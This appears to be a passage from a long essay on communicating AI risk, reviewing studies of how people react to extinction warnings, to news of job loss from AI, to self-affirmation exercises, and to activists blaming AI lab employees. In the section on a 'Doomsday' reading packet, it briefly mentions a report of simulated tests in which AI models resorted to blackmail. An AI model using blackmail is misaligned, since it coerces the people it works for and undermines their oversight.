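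Participants could also do a more demanding task, searching up to eight pages of numbers for particular combinations. Each page they finished funded a real tree. None of the 11 methods made people plant more trees than the control group, and the gloomy material appeared to make them plant fewer.

According to the model, the cause would be fear without enough efficacy. But the methods that reduced tree planting also took the longest, so participants may have run out of time or patience. When the researchers adjusted for the time each method took, five other methods increased planting, though some of the reductions remained. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, a later tournament of the same kind, found ways to get people to act.

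The participants' average belief in climate change was already about 86 out of 100, so the result is better evidence about mobilising believers than about winning over sceptics. If the result carries over to AI, a frightening video might spread widely without bringing in many volunteers.

### Eighteen messages and a forced choice

The Seismic Foundation, which wants the public to engage with the risks of AI, compared the extinction warning with other messages. It surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025 (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025, *From Catastrophic to Concrete*). The researchers wrote 18 messages, three each on jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. They wanted to know which would make people most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting their representative.

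They used maximum difference scaling, or best-worst choice. Each question showed four of the messages at random, and respondents chose the most and the least compelling. Everyone answered 15 questions, so they saw each message three or four times on average. A message scores above zero if people pick it as the most compelling more often than as the least. The method is good at separating messages that people would otherwise rate much the same, because nobody can rate them all highly.

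Jobs ranked first and children second. Weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, and existential risk had the lowest average. It ranked last or second last in most demographic groups, but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

These scores can help a campaigner choose one subject for a poster, but they are only relative. One theme has to come first and another last, whether all 18 messages are persuasive or none are. The survey had no control group, did not measure whether anybody's views changed, and asked for no real signatures. The wording of single messages also mattered. A strange message about an AI therapist pulled down the score of the mental-health theme, whose other two messages averaged zero. With only three messages per theme, better or worse writing about extinction might have changed that theme's score too.

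Respondents were also judging what would move them, and people may not know this about themselves. In *Reactions to threatening health messages*, participants predicted the effects of booklets that earlier experiments had tested. They expected the more threatening booklets to make readers feel more at risk, but in the earlier experiments those booklets had made readers feel less at risk.

A low rank does not prove defensive rejection. Someone may choose the extinction message as the least compelling because she is frightened and wants it to go away. But she may also have thought about extinction and consider it very unlikely, believe in the danger but doubt that a petition would help, or worry more about her daughter's job. The survey would record the same answer in each case. A message can also persuade people who would rank it low, since the extinction headlines in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments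 made readers take the danger more seriously.

### Do people shut out reminders of death?

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological reasons why extinction warnings might fail. People underestimate exponential growth, so rapid progress in AI seems unrealistic to them. They also engage less with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. Third, terror management theory holds that reminders of death cause deep anxiety, and that people protect themselves by clinging to their self-esteem and their view of the world. Trippenbach and colleagues infer that most people will actively dismiss a message as stark as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies", but acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence of this for AI.

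Some of the theory's best-known evidence has failed to replicate. In a 1994 experiment, Jeff Greenberg and colleagues asked Americans to write about either their own death or another subject, and then to read one essay that praised the United States and one that criticised it. Those who had written about death more strongly preferred the author who praised the country. The Many Labs 4 project (Klein and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiment in 17 laboratories, with 1,550 participants after exclusions. Some laboratories followed advice from the original authors and others designed their own version, but the effect did not appear in either group.

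Defenders of the theory, including one of its founders, Tom Pyszczynski, replied that the project had departed from its plan by including laboratories with too few participants. When they left those laboratories out, they reported, the effect appeared in the ones that had followed the expert advice. Suzanne Hoogeveen and colleagues later reanalysed the data under many rules for whom to include, and most of their analyses gave evidence against the effect.

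These failures make terror management theory a poor basis for advice to campaigners. But the failures don't show that people listen calmly to talk of their own death, because participants in that experiment were reacting to essays about America. People may well avoid messages about death simply because such messages are unpleasant.

The Seismic paper's own evidence is also hard to reconcile with the theory. Public interest rose most sharply when the news reported that teenagers had died by suicide after talking to chatbots. Google searches for "AI suicide" jumped in August 2025, while searches for "AI extinction" stayed low. If reminders of death were enough to make people turn away, they should have turned away from these stories too. Trippenbach and colleagues explain the interest by saying that any parent can imagine losing a child. They similarly argue that *The Day After*, a 1983 film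 about nuclear war, influenced the public because many people at the time remembered bombed cities. On this account, whether people can picture the danger matters more than whether it involves death.

### Ninety-seven readers of a "Doomsday" packet

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms changes what people think of it. The researchers gave most participants neutral articles about language models or recommendation systems. To check that a single sitting could change anyone's mind, they gave another group a "Doomsday" packet with excerpts from three alarming texts: an overview of catastrophic AI risks, a *New York Times* article about Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google, and a report by the AI company Anthropic on simulated tests in which AI models resorted to blackmail.

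The packet was seven or eight pages long. Of the 100 Americans who received it, at least 97 answered seven or more of nine comprehension questions correctly, and the analysis covers those 97. Fear evidently didn't stop them from understanding what they read, although they earned $16.50 for completing the study.

After reading, they rated AI's effect on society less favourably, by 0.40 points on a five-point scale. Their confidence that testing can make AI safe fell by 0.32. Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit a real change and no change, favoured a change by about 147,000 to 1 for the effect on society and by 37 to 1 for testing.

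Agreement with statements that humans might lose control of AI fell by 0.14, and the Bayes factor was inconclusive. This drop doesn't necessarily mean failure, because the participants answered different questions before and after. One of the first set was whether AI can influence people's opinions, which is easy to accept, while one of the second was whether humans may become unable to turn advanced AI off. Agreement fell more in the groups that read neutral articles, by between 0.29 and 0.75.

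The groups started at about the same level, so the Doomsday readers finished more worried about losing control than any other group. Hou and colleagues did not report a test of this difference, but comparing the groups is fairer than comparing answers to different questions. The gap with readers of neutral articles on language models was small, and the gap with those who read about recommendation systems was much larger.

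The experiment's questions did not cover extinction or what readers intended to do, and readers answered them immediately after reading. They had also agreed to finish the packet, but someone who finds the same article on a phone can stop at the headline.

### An evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, about 180 people came to a talk at Harvard University on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for 13 minutes. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as the possibility that language models understand human values better because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions at the end.

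*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of 89 people who completed a survey both before and after the event. The survey asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe if nobody outside the AI companies did much to restrain them. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, and the average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. People also became somewhat more confident in their answers. The share who strongly agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%.

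The change depended on how much people said they had already heard or read about the subject.

| Earlier familiarity | People | Estimate rose | No change | Estimate fell | Average change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 |
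| Everyone, including one who had heard nothing | 89 | 33% | 61% | 7% | +6 |

None of the 15 relative newcomers became less worried, the opposite of what you would expect if blunt talk of extinction drove people away. The fall among the experts comes from only two people, so it may mean nothing.

The main weakness is that the audience selected itself. People who attend a talk with that title are willing to hear that everyone may die, and this audience was unusually worried before it began. AI researchers who answered a similar question in a 2023 survey, without the assumption about the companies, gave a median answer of 5%. Another 40 people answered the first audience survey but could not be matched to the second. If some of them left early because Soares had annoyed them, the figures overstate his success.

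Kestin and Soares also point out that people may feel pressure to report more worry after a talk that argues for it, even in an anonymous poll. The question about familiarity came only after the talk, so people impressed by Soares may have decided they had known little beforehand, which would exaggerate the pattern in the table. Soares had an obvious interest in the result. There was no comparison group, and nobody checked later whether the effect on the audience lasted.

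Together, the evening and the Doomsday packet are good evidence that people can take in a warning about extinction. But campaigners can't learn from either test how many other people would have refused to listen.

### A bestseller and a low priority

The book was a harder test because even its title was blunt. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if anyone builds a superintelligent machine with anything like present techniques, everyone on Earth will die, and they call for an international ban. Soares had defended this bluntness in an essay a few months earlier, arguing that people who believe in the danger should state it plainly because listeners take the claim less seriously when the speaker seems embarrassed. Stating it plainly is also more honest, since someone who expects extinction and talks only about jobs leaves out what they most want the listener to know.

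The title also conveys more efficacy than it seems to, because its threat is conditional and can be avoided if nobody builds the machine. It is less clear what an ordinary reader can do to bring this about, and the campaigner's listeners had the same problem.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* became a *New York Times* bestseller, so its title did not put everyone off. But many buyers were probably already interested in AI, and sales figures don't count people who saw the cover and didn't buy it. The book also didn't persuade everyone who read it. Jacob Aron, reviewing it for *New Scientist*, found its arguments superficially appealing but fatally flawed.

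Kestin and Soares cite a July 2023 poll of 1,001 American voters in which 70% agreed with the one-sentence statement on AI extinction risk from that May. A year later, about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed with it. Trippenbach and colleagues report that around 60% of people in several polls up to 2025 said they were concerned about losing control of AI. But when Seismic surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries in June 2025, respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem.

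Many people agree that the danger is serious when a pollster asks, and then worry about something else. Their answers don't look like mass denial. Some may be managing their fear, as Witte's model suggests, some may be agreeing out of politeness, and some may have reasonably decided to worry about problems they can do something about. A campaign could learn more by sending half its audience an extinction warning alone and the other half the same warning with the date of a vote and a phone number to call, then counting the calls from each half.

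## Workers and artists told that a machine can do their work

When the Seismic Foundation asked Americans which messages about AI would make them act, jobs ranked first and extinction last. Campaigners therefore have good reason to talk about work, but this often means telling someone in the audience that software can now do what they spent years learning.

### Worth, skill and being needed

A bookkeeper's firm might buy software that does most of her work but keep her on at full pay. Her colleagues might then stop bringing her the problems that only she could once solve, and she would know that the firm could manage without her.

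Two researchers at a French business school interviewed people about the threat of automation. According to IÉSEG's *Workplace automation*, they found that jobs contribute to people's self-esteem, give them social ties they rely on, and form part of their picture of the world, since it is hard to imagine a world without work. In the researchers' experiments, exposure to the threat lowered participants' self-esteem and their faith in their view of the world, as *Anxiety buffers and the threat of extreme automation* reports. The project builds on terror management theory, which has had trouble with replication, but the interview findings make sense without the theory.

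Seismic found something similar when it surveyed the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland in 2025. Trippenbach and colleagues report that 57% of respondents were concerned about AI's effect on jobs, and that 60% of students feared they would struggle to find work. In focus groups, people often talked about respect and about being replaceable. The researchers conclude that the worry concerns dignity as well as pay, noting that people were worried even though American unemployment was only 4.2%. The unemployment figure is weak evidence for this, because someone can have a job today and reasonably expect to lose it in two years. The focus group comments are better evidence, though they can't show how many others feel the same.

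Workers who fear that others will think less of them may be right. *AI-induced dehumanization* found that when AI agents showed social and emotional skills, people attributed a humanlike mind to them and then judged human employees to be less human, which led to various forms of mistreatment. The effect was weaker when the agents had abilities that no human has. A call-centre worker may therefore have more to fear from a friendly chatbot than from one that is obviously a machine, even if neither replaces her.

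Artists have a further complaint, because AI companies trained their models on artists' work, usually without asking. In October 2024, thousands of writers, musicians, actors and visual artists signed a statement calling this unlicensed use "a major, unjust threat to the livelihoods of the people behind those works". An illustrator who signed it was saying that a company had taken her drawings to build her competitor. Her complaint is about consent and payment, and it may be correct whether or not she also feels hurt. A speaker who only sympathises with her fear of change does not address that complaint.

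### How real the loss is

Some of the loss has probably begun. In August 2026, the Stanford researchers Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. A gap like this can have other causes, such as a hiring slump in the industries where those jobs are common, but it is large enough for a graduate to take seriously.

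The same update's title begins "No Widespread Displacement", so claiming that AI is already destroying jobs everywhere goes beyond the evidence. Trippenbach and colleagues also cite a German study covering 2000 to 2020, which found that AI had no sizeable effect on workers' well-being or mental health. If anything, workers rated their health better, perhaps because their jobs had become less physically demanding. But its data predate ChatGPT, and Germany has strong labour institutions, which usually protect a freelance illustrator less than a factory employee.

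Strong protections like Sweden's don't always reassure people either. Futurion (2026), a Swedish think-tank that worked with Seismic, reports that Swedes expected AI to worsen unemployment, and that this worry was more common in Sweden than in the five countries Seismic had surveyed the year before.

King's College London found that people in Britain widely feared what AI will do to jobs but were somewhat less concerned about their own. Some may be protecting themselves from bad news. Others may know their own work well enough to see what software can't do, but know other people's jobs only from headlines. If most people believe their job is safer than average, many of them must be wrong, but a speaker can't tell from a survey which ones.

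### What people value after reading about AI

The psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin became interested in how people react to AI's progress when the program AlphaGo was beating the world's best Go players. Santoro recalls in Simmons (2023), *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI*, that people discussing such milestones often seemed defensive, and the conversation would turn to what AI could not yet do.

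He and Monin listed 20 human attributes. Ten were shared with AI, such as using logic, using language and remembering things. The other ten seemed distinctive to humans, such as being moral, feeling love and having a sense of humour. To check this division, they asked 200 people how capable humans and AI were of each. Respondents rated humans higher on all 20, but only slightly higher on the shared attributes and much higher on the distinctive ones.

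About 800 other people then took part in the main experiment. Half read an article entitled "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution", and the rest read about the remarkable qualities of trees. All of them rated how essential each attribute was to being human. Those who had read about AI rated the distinctive attributes as more essential than those who had read about trees did. In a later experiment, just telling participants that AI was improving had the same effect. Santoro and Monin, writing for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, say they ran four experiments with nearly 5,000 people in all, and they call the result the "AI effect".

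The participants changed their view of what is essential to being human without rejecting any claim about AI, so "moving the goalposts" doesn't quite describe what they did. A woman can accept that a program writes better than she does and also decide that love matters more to being human than she had thought. Her new view may even be more accurate, because "essential to being human" can mean whatever sets people apart, which depends on what they are compared with. Monin points out that people who compared themselves with animals named language, reason and logic. The same answer would be odd in a comparison with a machine that uses all three.

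People who had read about AI did not rate the shared attributes as any less essential, although Santoro and Monin had expected them to. These readers only gave more weight to the other attributes. Neither explanation fits this result neatly. Someone who wanted to protect her pride might have decided that logic had never mattered much, and someone updating a list of what makes people unique should have marked logic down because it no longer makes them unique.

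One way to tell whether people are defending a conclusion or revising their view is to watch what they do when AI improves again. Suppose a man says that humour makes us human, then switches to spirituality after a chatbot makes him laugh. He is protecting his conclusion if he switches every time, but revising his view if he said beforehand what would change his mind and then changed it. The participants read about AI in the months before ChatGPT was widely known, so they had probably not yet encountered a chatbot that seemed to have a personality.

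A study of art came closer to isolating a defensive reaction because only the meaning of the object changed, as with the yellow test strips. *Defending humankind* (Millet, Buehler and colleagues, 2023) found that people liked the same artwork less when they believed AI had made it. They also considered it less creative and felt less awe, especially if they thought only humans could be creative. Millet and colleagues think the viewers were defending this belief. Yet it can be reasonable to care who made a picture, just as a father may prefer his daughter's drawing to an identical print. Calling the same picture less creative is harder to justify, unless the viewer is judging how it was made.

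Workers who come to value creativity more may also be planning their careers around it. *Fears about AI push workers to embrace creativity over coding* (Dolan, 2025) describes research in which people who saw automation as a threat to their job prospects tended to value creativity more. That plan depends on employers continuing to pay for human creativity, and illustrators have already built their careers on that. Monin expects employers to want more interpersonal skills. He may be right, but a speaker shouldn't offer this as consolation to a translator who may have to pay next month's rent without her usual clients.

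### How self-affirmation works

Self-affirmation is an attempt to make threatening news easier to consider without changing the news. The psychologist Claude Steele, who set out the theory in 1988, argued that people want to see themselves as good and capable overall, and can put up with a failure in one part of life if they feel secure in another. *The Psychology of Self-Defense*, by Sherman and Cohen, begins with the example of a baseball batter, who can have a long and lucrative career while failing 70% of the time. He has to cope with thousands of failures, each of which could threaten his sense of worth.

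In a typical experiment, participants first say which values matter most to them. Half then write for a few minutes about one of those values, such as friendship or faith, and why it is important. The other half do a writing task that doesn't affirm their values. Epton, a psychologist who works on the method, explains that both groups then read the same information about a health risk. Finally, the researchers measure how far participants accept the message, what they intend to do and, in some studies, what they actually do.

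In theory, writing about her friends gives a heavy drinker less need to find fault with evidence about alcohol, because being wrong about her drinking would no longer make her feel worthless. *Self-affirmations provide a broader perspective on self-threat* (2015) supports part of this account. Affirmed participants considered the threatened part of themselves just as important as other participants did, but were less likely to think it defined them completely.

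Four experiments in *When self-affirmations reduce defensiveness* (2010) suggest that the exercise may work only if people do it before they start to defend themselves. EBSCO's *Self-affirmation Theory* warns that an affirmation can also backfire if it concerns the same part of life as the threat. A translator who has just heard that AI can do her work might do better to think about being a good sister than about her feel for languages.

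### Small effects on health, little on politics

Two 2015 reviews combined the experiments on health messages. *The impact of self-affirmation on health-behavior change* (Epton, Harris and colleagues) covered 144 tests, and *Self-affirmation and responses to health messages* (Sweeney and Moyer) covered 16 studies. The table gives the average benefit of self-affirmation in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Review | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
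|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting the message | Epton and colleagues | 0.17 | 0.03 to 0.31 |
| Intending to change | Epton and colleagues | 0.14 | 0.05 to 0.23 |
| Intending to change | Sweeney and Moyer | 0.26 | 0.04 to 0.48 |
| Changing behaviour | Epton and colleagues | 0.32 | 0.19 to 0.44 |
| Changing behaviour | Sweeney and Moyer | 0.27 | 0.11 to 0.43 |

All these effects are small. An effect of 0.17 means about 57% of affirmed participants accepted the message more readily than the average person in the comparison group.

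Epton and colleagues found a larger effect on behaviour than on acceptance, which is strange. If affirmation works by helping people accept the message, one would expect a smaller effect on behaviour. Sweeney and Moyer also found that studies with a larger effect on intentions did not have a larger effect on behaviour. Perhaps affirmation changes behaviour in another way, such as by giving people more confidence. The behaviour tests were also small, averaging about 59 participants each, and small studies tend to exaggerate an effect when journals prefer positive results. Someone who warns about AI mostly wants listeners to consider the claim, so the relevant figure is the 0.17 for acceptance, and the true effect could be close to zero.

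Affirmed people may also consider a message fairly and find it unconvincing. In *Open-mindedness can decrease persuasion amongst adolescents*, teenagers received a message about physical activity, and those who had affirmed themselves expected to do less of what it recommended than the comparison group did (average ratings of 2.74 and 3.03). This was the only outcome on which the groups as a whole differed reliably, so the difference may be due to chance. But if affirmation does make people more open-minded, it will probably make a poor argument less persuasive.

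Results on political beliefs are weaker. The review *Changing beliefs or changing behavior?* cites evidence that people who complete a self-affirming task are more likely to accept corrections, even of beliefs tied to their identity. But *Self-Affirmation and Identity-Driven Political Behavior* (Lyons, Farhart and colleagues, 2021) brought together experiments by several separate teams. The teams used different exercises and measured different political attitudes and beliefs, and they consistently found little effect.

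One possible reason is that a fact about the economy doesn't threaten most partisans very much. Affirmation can't relieve a threat that people don't feel, and a voter may reject the fact simply because she trusts her own party's account. News that software can do your job is more personal, like a health warning. But unlike a smoker, who can decide to quit, a translator can't make agencies keep hiring her.

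Carrier Management (2022) reports an online experiment in which 400 participants wrote about characteristics or values important to them, such as family, athletics or a sense of humour. The results suggested that this exercise, called self-affirmation, may help lessen fear of robots at work. Kai Chi Yam, who led the research, said that most people were "overestimating the capabilities of robots and underestimating their own capabilities". If he is right, reducing their fear would make their view more accurate. But he said this in October 2022, before ChatGPT came out. An exercise that only calms workers does little to help those who have good reason to worry.

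In a master's dissertation, *Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence in the Workplace*, Nunes (2026) tested whether self-affirmation would make 200 people more willing to accept AI at work. Neither study measured whether self-affirmation makes people consider warnings about AI more fairly. No published experiment appears to have tested this for warnings of AI catastrophe or extinction.

### Metaphors and definitions

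A campaigner can't ask everyone who picks up a leaflet to write about their values before reading it. *The route to improve the effectiveness of negative PSAs*, a paper on public service announcements, adds that people who value different things would need different affirmations. Framing is easier to use with a large audience.

The FrameWorks Institute, an American organisation that studies how to communicate about social issues, tested ways of framing AI on 8,255 people. Its *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes interviews, group discussions and three survey experiments. The researchers tested metaphors, such as comparing AI to a rigged game or to an amplifier that turns up the biases in its data. They also tested appeals to values such as justice and civil rights, and explanations of how AI can treat people unfairly in health care, policing and child welfare.

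In the survey experiments, participants read a short message for at least 30 seconds, while a comparison group read nothing. The researchers then measured people's understanding of AI and their support for policies to prevent it from causing harm. The messages were all about what AI is and the bias in it, so the experiments can't show how to tell people that AI may take their work.

The institute's pilot survey is more relevant to workers, because it was about what people think AI is. Its 250 participants answered nine questions about AI, read one of five short definitions, and answered the questions again. All the definitions described AI as a way of finding patterns in large amounts of data. Participants' understanding improved afterward, and 21% said their understanding had changed. The two most effective definitions also made people focus less on AI as something sentient or conscious.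 Since every participant read a definition, it is unclear how much of the improvement came from answering the same questions twice.

Defining AI as software that finds patterns in data may correct the idea that it is conscious, but it could make the news about jobs harder to believe. A translator who has learned only this definition is unlikely to expect AI to draft a contract. A speaker who wants her to understand what is happening to her work should also show her what the software can do and what mistakes it makes, preferably using the kind of text she translates.

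### A message to translators

Suppose a speaker at a meeting of freelance translators says this:

"AI can now draft in seconds what takes you a morning, and agencies are cutting their rates. This has been coming for years. Those of you who learned to work with it will be all right, and the rest of you should have thought about it sooner."

She could say this instead:

"AI can now draft in seconds what takes you a morning, and agencies are cutting their rates. This has been coming for years, but nobody could have told you which skills would still pay today, and I can't promise that learning the software will save your work. You know when a sentence is correct but will offend its readers, and your clients have depended on that. If an agency wants you to correct AI drafts, ask it to pay you by the hour, because fixing a bad draft can take longer than translating from scratch. Ask for paid training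 too. We're taking evidence of rate cuts to the employment minister next month, so please write yours down before you leave."

The new version keeps the bad news but drops the promise that translators who learned to use AI would be all right, which the speaker had no way of knowing. In Verasight's December 2025 survey of 1,000 people, *Americans are split on whether working alongside AI will protect jobs*, 33% agreed that the threat to jobs would shrink if employees became better at using AI, 33% disagreed and the rest took neither side.

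The revised message also no longer suggests that translators are to blame. People in Seismic's focus groups cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the risk to their own jobs with political action, because they often thought it was up to them to retrain. The original message encourages this belief. A work futurist quoted by Imagining the Digital Future (2026) argues that society can't respond to job loss simply by telling workers to learn AI or be left behind. Workers can reasonably ask for help with retraining. JFF (2026), which surveyed workers and learners about AI, wants training institutions to offer chances to build AI skills through work-based learning.

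The speaker should include the sentence about the translators' skill because it is true and because the first message implied that they had been careless. The sentence doesn't claim that AI will never learn to notice an offensive phrase, which would give the translators reason to feel deceived when the software improved. It also isn't a self-affirmation exercise, since it praises the very skill that the news threatens.

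The requests give listeners something to do, which research on fear suggests will help, but the requests may fail. An agency with a hundred other freelancers can refuse one who asks for hourly pay, so the speaker also needs the evidence for the minister. With illustrators, she would have to change the requests. She might suggest a contract clause that forbids clients to train AI on the illustrators' drawings, but she should not imply that this makes up for the drawings companies have already used.

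## Lab employees told that they are to blame

People who build AI hear that they are doing wrong. On 1 September 2025, the activist Guido Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco. Two days in, he called on Anthropic's managers, directors and employees to stop their "reckless actions" immediately. According to The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London are calling for an end* (2025), he took vitamins and electrolytes but no calories, and two other men went on hunger strike over AI that month.

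In his statement, *Hunger strike in front of Anthropic*, Reichstadter wrote that AI companies were already causing serious harm and were racing to build systems that experts warned could destroy life on Earth. Michaël Trazzi began his own strike outside Google DeepMind and, in *Hunger strike 2, this time in front of DeepMind*, asked its staff to do everything they could to stop the race.

### Gambling with other people's lives

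The accusation rests on a rule most people accept, that nobody may put others in serious danger without their consent. A man who races his car through a village does wrong even if he hits nobody. The strikers think people who build frontier AI are endangering everyone on Earth without their consent. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed the 2023 statement on extinction, so their employees can hardly claim they weren't warned. To stop, an engineer would have to refuse the work or resign.

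Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist at the University of New Mexico, is harsher. In *Top Professor Condemns AGI Development*, a July 2025 interview published by Shapira, he called it "frankly evil" to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do almost any intellectual task a person can.

An employee may disagree for reasons other than hurt feelings. She may think the danger is tiny. Or she may believe that it is real but that someone less careful would take her job if she left, or that she needs access to the newest models to make them safer. The replacement argument has an obvious weakness, since staff at every lab can make it about the other labs, and the race continues partly because they do. But it has some merit, because one resignation will hardly delay a company with thousands of employees.

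### Resenting the person who refuses

*The Rejection of Moral Rebels* (Monin, Sawyer and Marquez, 2008) describes four studies of how people react to someone who refuses on principle to do what they themselves have done. In one, some participants had to pick a culprit from a line-up of burglary suspects in which the obvious choice was the only African American, while others only observed the task. Both groups then evaluated a supposed earlier participant who had refused to choose and called the task offensive. The observers preferred him to someone who had accused the Black suspect, but participants who had just accused the suspect themselves disliked him.

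They seem to have disliked him because they expected him to look down on them. In another of the studies, participants who first did a self-affirmation exercise did not show this dislike.

Minson and Monin (2011), in *Do-Gooder Derogation*, looked for the same reaction to vegetarians. They asked 47 students who ate meat to rate the morality of vegetarians and non-vegetarians, and to guess how vegetarians would rate both. On a seven-point scale, the students rated vegetarians 0.32 points above non-vegetarians, but expected vegetarians to rate themselves 2.89 points above non-vegetarians. The students also wrote down three words they associated with vegetarians. Nearly half the students included at least one negative word, such as "preachy" or "self-righteous". The more superior they expected vegetarians to feel, the more negative their words were (a correlation of -0.52).

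People who already disliked vegetarians may also have imagined them to be smug, so a second study, with 255 students, changed only the order of the questions. Half the students thought about how vegetarians would judge them before rating vegetarians on traits such as kindness and intelligence, and the other half rated vegetarians first. The first group's ratings were lower by about a third of a standard deviation.

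The students also overestimated how harshly vegetarians judge meat-eaters. In a follow-up survey of 67 people, meat-eaters expected vegetarians to rate their morality at -1.14 on a scale from -3 to 3, but the 24 vegetarians surveyed gave an average rating of -0.33.

None of these participants worked at an AI company, but a colleague who resigns on principle is in much the same position as the man who refused to pick a suspect. Those who stay could have resigned too, and may suspect that he thinks less of them. A vegetarian can provoke this suspicion without saying anything, but a hunger striker accuses the employees openly. That could provoke more resentment, or less if he judges them less harshly than they had imagined.

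The reason someone gives for refusing may also matter. *Derogation of Morally-Motivated Minorities* (Judge, Fernando and Tan, 2019) found that people expected more reproach from a vegan who spoke of moral duty than from one who spoke of consequences, and liked the first vegan less. An engineer who says "I left because I thought we would hurt people" might therefore annoy former colleagues less than one who says "I left because this work is wrong".

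Employees can also respond without resentment. In a study of people who raise moral objections at work, Wellman, Mayer and colleagues (2016) note that earlier findings conflict on how others react. Some suggest that an objection can remind people of values they share and make them think better of the objector.

People can also dislike a critic without rejecting what the critic says. In Minson and Monin's second study, students who first had the chance to criticise vegetarians then defended eating meat slightly less than the other group did, at 4.92 against 5.15 on a seven-point scale. Their average was close to the 4.85 of 37 students who had faced no threat. Criticising vegetarians may have relieved some of the pressure to reject their message. Minson and Monin had not predicted this result and asked for more research before anyone relied on it. Still, employees who complain bitterly about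 a protester may be thinking about what he said.

### Doubting the problem because of the cure

Employees who are blamed are also asked to give up a lot. People sometimes doubt that a problem exists when they dislike the proposed remedy, which Campbell and Kay (2014) call "solution aversion" in their paper *Solution Aversion*. Duke Today's *Denying Problems When We Don't Like the Solutions* (2014) describes their experiment, in which Republicans and Democrats read a statement that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees this century and then considered a policy to deal with it. Among Republicans, 22% believed that temperatures would rise at least that much when the policy was a carbon tax or another form of regulation, compared with 55% when it relied on the free market, for instance through new green technology. The policy made no difference to what Democrats believed.

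Similarly, liberals who supported gun control were more likely to play down how often violent break-ins happen when the proposed remedy was to loosen gun laws.

The experiments were small, with between 120 and 188 participants each, and the researchers said that larger samples would give a clearer picture. More charitably, a Republican who sees a warming forecast next to a carbon tax may suspect that someone exaggerated the forecast to sell the tax. Such distrust is sometimes reasonable, though the gap between 22% and 55% is large for a forecast that had not changed.

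If the effect extends to AI, an engineer would find "AI could kill everyone, so you must resign" harder to believe than "AI could kill everyone, so we need inspectors", although both make the same claim about the danger. If she resigned, she might lose a large salary, company shares and most of her friends. Critics of the labs often assume that this much money must distort what employees believe.

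A larger experiment gives some reason to doubt that assumption. Stoetzer and Zimmermann (2024), in *A representative survey experiment of motivated climate change denial*, tested 4,000 American adults. They let some participants take $20 that would otherwise have gone to fighting climate change, and about 41% took it. Participants then guessed how many of 100 climate scientists doubt that human activities are the main cause of global warming, and could earn money for an accurate answer. If people deceive themselves to excuse selfishness, those who had the chance to take the money should have guessed higher. They guessed slightly lower, averaging 33 against 36 in a comparison group that could only divide the money between two climate charities, but the difference was not statistically significant.

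Among people who could take the money, 50% chose a misleading video that played down climate change over an accurate one, compared with 51% of the comparison group.

Both results could be right, because the experiment tested the temptation of money, while Campbell and Kay studied remedies that clash with people's politics. Twenty dollars is also a much smaller temptation than a career. Still, a critic who tells an engineer that she believes only what she is paid to believe is claiming more than the research shows.

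### Miller's case for stigma

People who favour blame have a practical argument too. In *A moral backlash against AI will probably slow down AGI* (2023), Miller argued that public disgust could delay AI more than "even the most draconian" regulations. He expected unemployment, sexual uses of AI and AI-assisted violence to set it off. He thought that once the public saw AI research as evil, the disgust would spread to everyone connected with it. Talented people would leave for computer games or cybersecurity, where they could earn well without shame. Investors would sell their shares in AI companies to avoid the association, and suppliers of chips, office space and legal services would refuse to serve those companies. Governments would find it easier to agree on a ban, because voters would already want one.

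Miller rejected violence and said he took no position on whether such a backlash would be good. He conceded that researchers in some controversial fields had learned to live with stigma, but thought AI researchers would be easier to shame because they were used to being admired.

His historical examples are less encouraging than he suggests. He wrote that horror at mustard gas in the First World War made it "fairly easy" to ban chemical weapons. But the Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned only their use in war, and governments went on making and storing them for decades. A treaty banning production took effect in 1997. Human cloning, his other main example, supports him better, since governments and scientists turned against it quickly. But nobody had a large business in cloning people, whereas AI companies already have customers and investors who would resist a ban.

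Tobacco is more like AI in this respect. Smoking has become much less glamorous and less common in rich countries, but governments also raised taxes, restricted advertising and banned smoking in bars, so it is hard to know how much shame contributed. Cigarette makers can still hire chemists, just as arms manufacturers can still hire engineers after decades of protest. These cases suggest that stigma can help make a law possible, but that an industry can survive even heavy stigma.

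Stigma may also drive out the wrong people. The first engineers to leave a despised company would probably be those who care most what others think of their conduct. Their replacements, who might care less, would then decide whether to report a failed safety test.

Another objection, from a commenter on *A moral backlash against AI will probably slow down AGI*, was that the outrage would probably come from misuse of limited AI systems, so the resulting laws would miss most of the danger. A backlash against fake pornography, for example, might shut down image generators without affecting the training of more powerful models.

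Miller has also complained that many people who fear AI have learned to be too nice to the companies. When critics speak only of "shared challenges", a company can present itself as one of the concerned parties, hire some of the critics and keep building. Politeness can also mislead the employees. If an engineer's friends all believe she is endangering the world but never tell her, she may conclude that they don't really believe it.

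### What insiders can offer

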